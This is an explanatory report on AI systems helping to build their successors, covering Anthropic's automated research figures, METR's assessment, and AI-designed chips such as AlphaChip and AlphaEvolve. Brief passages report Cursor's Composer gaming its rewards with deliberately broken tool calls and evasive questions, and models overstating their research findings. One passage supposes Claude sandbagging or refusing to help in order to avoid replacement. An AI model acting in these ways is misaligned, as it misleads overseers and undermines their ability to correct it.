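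A model's weights are far too large for it to read as text, but the 27-billion-parameter model partly overcame this by writing programs that summarised them. If a model is capable enough, file access and a way to run tests can be enough to make its frozen weights editable. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every new version before anyone uses it.

### Chips with the weights built in

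Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, into the circuits of its HC1 chip. Software therefore cannot change the weights, whatever permissions it has. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip cannot run any other model.

The attraction is speed and cost. Ordinary AI chips use much of their time and energy moving weights from memory to the circuits that compute with them. The HC1 avoids this by storing and using the weights in the same place. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, claims that the HC1 produces 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, nearly ten times as many as its best competitors. At that speed, a 1,000-word answer would take less than a tenth of a second. Bajic also says the system costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the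 power. The main drawback so far is that the model became less accurate when Taalas compressed most of its weights to 3 bits each.

Even this model is not completely fixed. Operators can change how much text it reads at once and can add LoRA adapters, which must be stored in writable memory. An adapter could change the model's behaviour without changing the built-in weights. A scaffold could also save notes and tools for the model, as with other models.

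Replacing the built-in weights requires a new chip. Taalas says it can produce one about two months after receiving a model, and CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers need to change. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) also reports that the chip maker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. Bajic planned to put a frontier model on the next chip, HC2, by winter. According to CBINEWS, HC2 is designed for models of about 20 billion weights, so a much larger model would presumably need several chips.

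### What deployed models do in late 2026

Language models are still normally deployed with frozen weights. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described language models as trained once, frozen and deployed. Developers have put more effort into memory features, which save information about a user and supply it to an unchanged model. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that these will spread first, because people can inspect and undo them. Routine weight updates would also need protection against poisoned data and a reliable way to restore an earlier version.

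Some developers are working on models that update their weights during use. Nvidia has published a method called TTT-E2E, in which a model trains on a text while reading it. The method needs no teacher because the text supplies the correct next words. TTT-E2E is a research result. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had begun using something similar, because developers disclose little about how often they update their models.

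Cursor, which makes programming tools, comes closest to continually updating the model in a product. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and Cursor has reported needing only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. In 2026 it extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains Composer on them, and can release new weights every five hours. The weights do not change between releases, and the company's training system makes every update.

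The gains from this have been modest. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results, users kept Composer's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also learned to game its rewards. It sometimes made deliberately broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, or put off a risky edit by asking unnecessary questions.

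## Laboratories where models help to build their successors

Models at the largest laboratories contribute much more to their successors than Cursor's coding agent does to its own. They write training code, run experiments and check one another's changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures on the practice and let outsiders examine it.

### How a model without write access takes part

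Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to cost less to train. An engineer gives this goal to an agent that runs on the current model, and the work might then go as follows:

1. The agent reads the training code and finds that the processors often stand idle, waiting for data. It writes a change that loads the data earlier.
2. It trains one small model with the old code and one with the new, and compares the time and the error.
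3. Reviewers examine the change. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, which is also Claude, looks for bugs and security flaws before a change can join the shared code.
4. The company trains a new model with the improved code, tests it, and decides whether to release it.
5. Agents that run on the new model take over the work.

The current model's weights never change. The agent needed only some processor time for the experiment and an account that could propose changes to the training code. The company controls both.

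Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces changes faster than people can read them. When the company ran its automated reviewer over old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

### How much of the work Claude does

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports a share of over 90 per cent for September, citing the company's stock-market filing.

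Some of that rise may come from a change in what the company counted. In the spring, Anthropic's leaders were already quoting 90 per cent or more, but their figures included scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent covered only lines merged into production.

The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the filing puts the daily figure per engineer for the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. The same must apply to the larger figure.

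Even if all the extra code were useful, research would not go 45 times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up part of a job:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the part used to take, and *s* is how many times faster it has become. If writing code took half the time on a project and is now 45 times faster, the whole project goes just under twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before.

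In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic cited in a February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

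### From faster code to research judgement

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

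The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these numbers do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, and the company warns against reading them that way. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. It shows very rapid progress on a task where people had already set the goal and the measure of success.

In another study, the agents had more freedom. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. They had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using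 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

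Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, which made the person easier to beat. On another 127 moments, when the person's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude could often help a researcher who was going wrong, but was much less likely to improve on the choices of one who was doing well.

### The work that Claude leads

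In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

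To get these numbers, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind was. Claude may be too generous in rating work done by Claude models. But a constant bias would raise both the February and August figures, so it would not easily explain such a steep rise.

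Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extends the trend. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. He may be right, but the tasks Claude already leads are presumably easier to hand over, and handing over the choice of research direction might take much longer than the trend suggests.

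Anthropic's data also shows that people see very little of this activity. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it processed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a human reviewer receives the 50 or so with the highest priority. People still approve the training of a successor, but other programs check nearly all the steps that lead to it.

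### METR's assessment

METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers. METR is a donation-funded non-profit that accepts free use of models but no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

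The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how quickly scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose before then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Calculation | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
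| Same data, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR offers two possible explanations for why the rate is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

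METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, other causes alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, though it thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

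The result was higher than many people expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue this.

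The estimate also fits what Anthropic's staff reported, given a reasonable view of how their output affects progress. Anthropic had claimed that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that progress should double when staff effectively work about five times as fast. On that view, a fourfold gain in March, even if somewhat exaggerated, could easily lead to roughly doubled progress by the autumn.

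Outsiders cannot check most of the assessment, which is its main weakness. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion. METR also says that much of the missing evidence had several reasonable interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

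Anthropic sounded more cautious in public than in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private numbers to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the main indicators.

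This tiny difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as one of its safety thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

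Few other laboratories allow comparable scrutiny. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic's figures alone don't show whether its competitors have sped up more or less than it has.

### Agents that had to find a new method

Two tests outside the companies had much less encouraging results. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated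 their findings in their reports.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. But they already had information about the human method, so their scores do not measure their ability to invent it.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves. Those researchers then judged the agents' papers and rejected both. With only two questions, the study is closer to a pair of case studies than a measurement, but the researchers knew the problems far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

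This seems to conflict with a laboratory moving twice as fast because of AI, partly because the standards of comparison differ. A successful published method has been selected from many attempts by many people, most of them unreported, whereas the agents in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors competed with two researchers who had a week.

More importantly, a laboratory can speed up a lot without any help in finding new methods. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If people supply the ideas and agents test them in a day rather than a week, the laboratory can try more ideas. Epoch AI's test therefore does not refute METR's estimate, but it is evidence against the claim that models could already run the process without people. If models did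 run it alone, the false confidence in their reports would be a particular problem, because a laboratory that believed them would base later work on false results.

### How faster research feeds back

The improvement becomes recursive when a better successor helps with the research that produces its own successor. In *From AGI to ASI*, a team mostly at Google DeepMind describes three ways in which research progress can return to the research:

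- **Faster systems.** A more efficient algorithm lets an agent finish an experiment sooner, so the next one can start sooner.
- **More capable systems.** A better training method produces a model that chooses better experiments or makes fewer mistakes in them.
- **More systems at once.** If each copy needs half as much computing power, the same data centre can run twice as many, and they can work on different problems.

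None of these requires full automation. A model that reasons at length before answering can produce good worked solutions for training the next model, and the DeepMind team think this is plausibly happening already. AI can also improve the chips, as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did when it optimised a circuit.

The strength of this feedback determines the shape of growth. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on), infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This is hyperbolic growth, the mathematical basis for talk of a technological "singularity". No real system can follow the curve to its end, and the DeepMind team expect frictions to bend it into an S-shape long before then, though they do not know when the frictions will take effect.

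Their figures also help to show how much AI would have to speed up research to double the pace of progress. They estimate that each year brings 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending, and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give growth in "effective compute" of about 11 times a year:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

AI that writes training code mostly affects algorithmic efficiency, at least in the short run. Suppose that benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that hardware and spending grow as before. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 99-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold (11.25<sup>1.9</sup> ≈ 99). Algorithms would then have to become about 26 times as efficient each year instead of 3 times.

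This rough calculation uses industry-wide averages, and Anthropic's own rates may differ. But 26-fold a year is so large that either AI has transformed the company's research on algorithms and data, or part of the measured speed-up has another cause, such as benchmarks that no longer track effective compute in the same way. METR's wide uncertainty range is consistent with either explanation.

### Whether this is self-improvement

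Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could improve at an accelerating rate without any agent modifying itself. Developing AI consists of many separate tasks, such as proposing designs, preparing data and testing results, which different systems can automate. Developers can then use the resulting advances to improve those systems. None of the systems needs access to its own code or a desire to become more capable.

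Anthropic's practice is much closer to Drexler's account than to the seed AI that rewrites itself. The main difference from Drexler's account is that he imagined a collection of specialised services, while Anthropic uses one family of general models for much of the work.

Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, imagines two programs that modify each other. A rule against self-modification would permit both, because neither modifies itself, but the pair can change in all the ways that a single self-modifying program could. This makes the word "self" seem even less important. If two copies of Claude had write access to each other's weights, it would be pedantic to insist that neither could modify itself.

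Influence runs only one way, from a model to its successor, much as it does between versions of a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Programmers have long used one version of a compiler to build the next, including when the new version is better, and hardly anyone would say that the old compiler had improved itself.

The whole laboratory, with its people, models and computers, does improve itself. But laboratories did so before they had language models, whenever their researchers wrote better tools. The term "self-improvement" is therefore misleading unless "self" means the laboratory rather than the model. As models do more of the work and people less, it will become harder to separate the laboratory improving itself from the model improving itself.

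A system that can rewrite its own weights may change in minutes, perhaps without anybody noticing. A successor still needs a training run, which a company has to pay for and start, and people can examine the result before they put it to use. Anthropic wants developers to have the option to pause at such points, but it also has strong commercial reasons to continue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's filing as making "closing the loop" its core business plan and warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

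In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans considered an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could make more of them with more power, which it could get by creating another AI that specialised in acquiring power. But the new AI might keep the resources for its own purposes. The paperclip maker would then have the same control problem that people have with AI, and Gans showed that under some conditions it would prefer not to build the new AI.

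His argument applies best to an AI that cannot tell what goals its successor will have. An AI that could reliably copy its own goals into a more capable system would face much less risk. Neither today's models nor their developers are close to being able to do this. Anthropic worries that the occasional misalignment in current models could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation as models build their successors.

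Gans also assumed that the AI decides whether to create the successor. At Anthropic, people make that decision. If Claude had reasons to avoid being replaced by a model with different goals, it could refuse to help or do the work badly, but the company could still train the successor with code from its engineers or from another model.

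## AI systems that design the chips they run on

Models can also help design the chips that they or their successors will run on. AI has helped design commercial chips since 2020, mostly by taking over particular steps.

### From a plan to a working chip

A new processor goes through five stages:

1. Engineers settle the architecture: what the chip is for, how many arithmetic units and how much memory it has, and how data moves between them.
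2. They write the logic design, which describes the behaviour of each circuit in a language such as Verilog. A synthesis program translates this into a network of simple components called gates, and other programs verify that the circuits compute the right results.
3. They produce the layout, which gives every component and wire a position on the chip.
4. They send the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory makes the chip.
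5. They test the first samples, write software for the chip, confirm that the factory can make it reliably, and install it in data centres.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says the most advanced chips take 18 to 36 months to design. Designing a 3-nanometre chip costs $600 million to $650 million on average, and roughly 50 to 70 per cent of that pays for human labour. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which hopes to automate this labour, so it has a reason to stress the expense.

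Conventional software has done much of the work in the second and third stages for decades. AI now also proposes circuits, helps to verify them, arranges components, and writes software for the finished chip. As far as companies have disclosed, people still decide the architecture.

### AlphaChip

Chip layout is difficult because so many arrangements are possible. *MaskPlace* (Lai, Mu and Luo, 2022) puts the number at around 10 to the power of a few thousand, and reports that engineers need months of intense work to produce a good layout.

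Google researchers introduced an automatic method, now called AlphaChip, in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and a list of components and their connections. It places the large components, such as blocks of memory, one at a time, and a conventional program then fits in the small ones. The complete arrangement earns a reward:

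$$R = -(W + \lambda C + \gamma D)$$

Here *W* is the estimated total wire length, *C* measures how many wires crowd into the same area, and *D* measures how tightly the components are packed. λ and γ set how much *C* and *D* count. Long wires slow a chip down and waste power, and crowded areas may leave no room for the wires.

AlphaChip performs better when it has already been trained on chip designs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that, on an open-source processor called Ariane, a version without this training took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained version reached in 6 hours.

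Google used AlphaChip to lay out 10 blocks of its TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020. It used AlphaChip layouts for 15 blocks of the TPU v5p a year later and for 25 blocks of Trillium, which taped out in October 2022. In 2024 it also adopted seven layouts for Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. Other methods arranged the rest of each chip.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

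Some chip-design researchers doubted that AlphaChip was as good as Google claimed. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues questioned Google's results after reimplementing the method and comparing it with commercial software. They also argued that AlphaChip benefited from a starting arrangement supplied by another tool, and that its reward was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-software company Synopsys, went further in a leading computing magazine, where he alleged cherry-picking and misreporting.

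Goldie and colleagues, who include AlphaChip's two lead creators, reply that Cheng and colleagues tested a much weaker system:

| | Google's published test | Cheng and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks used for practice | 20 | 0 |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm | 45 nm and 12 nm |

Goldie and colleagues compare judging AlphaChip without practice to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. They also reran AlphaChip on a TPU block without the starting arrangement, and the total wire length was slightly shorter, at 5,133 instead of 5,176. The journal *Nature*, which published the method in 2021, investigated the complaints and upheld the paper in 2024. Goldie and colleagues also say that Markov did not disclose his job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, or that he had co-written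 one of the papers he was reviewing.

The lack of practice on earlier chips is a serious flaw in the 2023 test, because the method is designed to learn from them. But the reply does not establish how AlphaChip compares with the best commercial software today. Google's blind comparison dates from May 2020. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with a few ties in each case. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the details, so nobody outside the company can check them.

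The growing number of layouts in Google's chips seems to me better evidence. A company would be unlikely to put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar product three times to protect a research paper's reputation. This shows that AlphaChip is useful for the narrow task of layout. It cannot write a circuit or decide what a chip should do.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is more general because it uses language models to edit code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

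1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other versions and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit. The smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many ideas quickly, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
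4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It starts with easy tests, so that bad versions drop out before they use much computing time.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the new version with its scores and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve edits whatever program people give it, without changing Gemini's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine works in a similar way but edits its own scaffold. The method works only where a computer can score the results, as it can in much of chip design and programming.

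### A hardware change and three software changes

Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which does most of the heavy computation in a neural network. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power without changing its function. AlphaEvolve found a way to remove some unnecessary bits. A much simpler case of the same kind would be replacing the first of these lines with the second:

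```verilog
wire [15:0] total = a + b;
wire [8:0]  total = a + b;
```

The first line sets aside 16 bits for the sum of `a` and `b`. If both are 8-bit numbers, neither can exceed 255, so their sum cannot exceed 510 and fits into 9 bits.

TPU designers confirmed that AlphaEvolve's version was correct, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the process. The finished chip would therefore probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved.

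The second result was a change to the software used to train Gemini itself. Training multiplies large matrices, and a small program called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles that fit the chip's memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve used half of a collection of real matrix shapes to write a new rule for choosing the tile size, and Google tested the rule on the other half. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

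By Amdahl's law, those two numbers imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. Halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1 per cent. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken people several months.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for running a Transformer on graphics processors by 32 per cent. This software change helps a trained model answer faster but does not speed up training.

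The data-centre result was also a software change, this time to the program that assigns jobs to machines. A machine can run out of processor time while it still has plenty of free memory, which then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a rule that scores each machine able to take a job:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would take half of each. A machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, which leaves the second machine's cores free for a job that can use more of its memory.

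Google tested the rule in a simulator and then used it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It had been running for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google can use the recovered capacity for any kind of work, so the rule helps AI research only to the extent that Google uses the capacity for it.

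The three software changes were thus worth more than the hardware change, and Google could use them on machines it already owned. AlphaEvolve is not a pure case of AI improving hardware, because it also sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. A system restricted to chip design could have changed the TPU circuit but not Gemini's training.

### Chips that exist in 2026

AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, then chief scientist there, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. It also found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, in two days instead of months. Google DeepMind does not say how much faster or more efficient the circuit made the chip, so it is unclear whether this was a bigger improvement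 than removing the unnecessary bits.

OpenAI's models helped to design Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI (2026) unveiled with the chip company Broadcom in June. Early samples were already running an OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in the laboratory.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open models. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at full load and completed requests in about a quarter to three fifths of the time. OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's rated power.

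It is much less clear how much of this came from AI. OpenAI reports its models helped explore possible designs, shorten the cycle of testing and correction, and improve the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted onto the chip. But it credits Broadcom's expertise and the close cooperation between its hardware and software teams as well. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* found it unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively.

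The same caution applies to the speed of development. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as normal for such a chip, but that period starts at the first concept. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts whom OpenAI invited to test the chip, say design work began in mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. That is still very fast, especially for a new team, but it roughly halves the apparent advantage.

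AI's contribution is easier to see in the software. OpenAI's team used GPT-Astra and the coding agent Codex to get three open models that were not in the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

### Announced tools and start-ups

Most of the other news in 2026 concerned tools for chip designers. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell most of the established design software, all market AI agents as autonomous engineers. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) observes that the agents "all answer to older tools", which still do the checking. Synopsys announced seven specialised agents in September and promised general availability by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips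 autonomously using AI*). In October it announced GPT-Synopsys, a model it is building with OpenAI to operate its design software (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

Ricursive Intelligence has attracted the most attention among the start-ups. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip, founded it in late 2025. Within two months it had raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Its main public product so far is Ripple, a language model that the company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes as a general-purpose version of the private model behind its chip-design platform. Ripple scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests agents that work at a computer's command line, but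 this score doesn't show that it can design a good chip.

Another start-up, Cognichip, claims that it can cut design times from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. The claim probably applies only to particular tasks, since even OpenAI needed nine months with Broadcom's help.

In October, Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a benchmark for AI agents that design chips. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6 per cent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. This suggests that agents are far from being able to design a chip alone. However, ChipAgents made the test difficult, so the score does not mean that agents fail at five out of six everyday design tasks.

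A shortage of training data may be part of the reason. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) notes that most real designs stay inside chip companies, whereas a model can learn ordinary programming from vast amounts of public code. Start-ups that want to make their own chips have particular trouble getting this data, because the companies that hold it see them as competitors. Huxiu expects quicker success for firms that sell agents to chip companies or build practice environments in which models can learn chip design.

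### What people still do and how long it takes

People choose the goals of a chip, write the evaluation functions and decide which proposals to accept. They have good reason to be careful, because a company can correct faulty software overnight but may have to manufacture a new chip to fix a hardware fault. Google's TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after the layouts scored better than human ones.

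Other firms then have to build the hardware. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, and Celestica supplies boards and racks. A company called Substrate used the AI system AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. But faster simulations do not by themselves shorten the physical steps of manufacturing.

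If work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024 and tape-out followed 16 months later, the factory received the design in the autumn of 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, and it planned to begin installing it by the end of the year. On that schedule, the project would take about 30 months from start to first deployment, including over a year after tape-out. If AI had eliminated the nine months of design, the project would still have taken about 21 months.

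Installing a new chip in large numbers also takes a long time after the first deployment, and most of a company's computing still runs on older chips in the meantime. OpenAI plans to install Jalapeño on the scale of gigawatts. At 700 watts per chip, one gigawatt could power at most 1.4 million of them.

Suppose a company has a million processors and installs 50,000 new ones a month, each twice as fast as the old ones. After six months, it has only 23 per cent more computing power than if it had installed the same number of old ones. A software change that doubled the speed of its existing processors could reach all of them within days.

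## Would a system that could redesign only its hardware be limited?

The laboratories that let AI help with chips also let it write software. A company could instead let its AI redesign the chips it runs on but deny it access to its own code, weights and training method. No laboratory has announced such a system, but it looks like a sensible precaution because the program would remain the one that people tested, and every improvement would have to go through a factory.

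How limited the system would be depends partly on how its owner uses the new chips. If the owner only moves the existing model onto them, the result is a fixed-model system. If the owner also uses the extra computing power to train a larger model with the old training code, the result is a retrained system.

### The same model on better chips

A system that can't change its model can still use better hardware to run faster, run more copies of itself and reason for longer. Taalas's HC1 chip already runs a 2024 model far faster than ordinary chips do.

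Lower cost may matter even more. *From AGI to ASI* considers a scenario in which the cost of running a fixed workload falls by a factor of four each year for ten years, or about a millionfold. A computing job that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000. The paper attributes much of this fall to better algorithms, but a large enough improvement in chips would have the same effect. Almost anyone could then afford a run like the one behind OpenAI's 2026 proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

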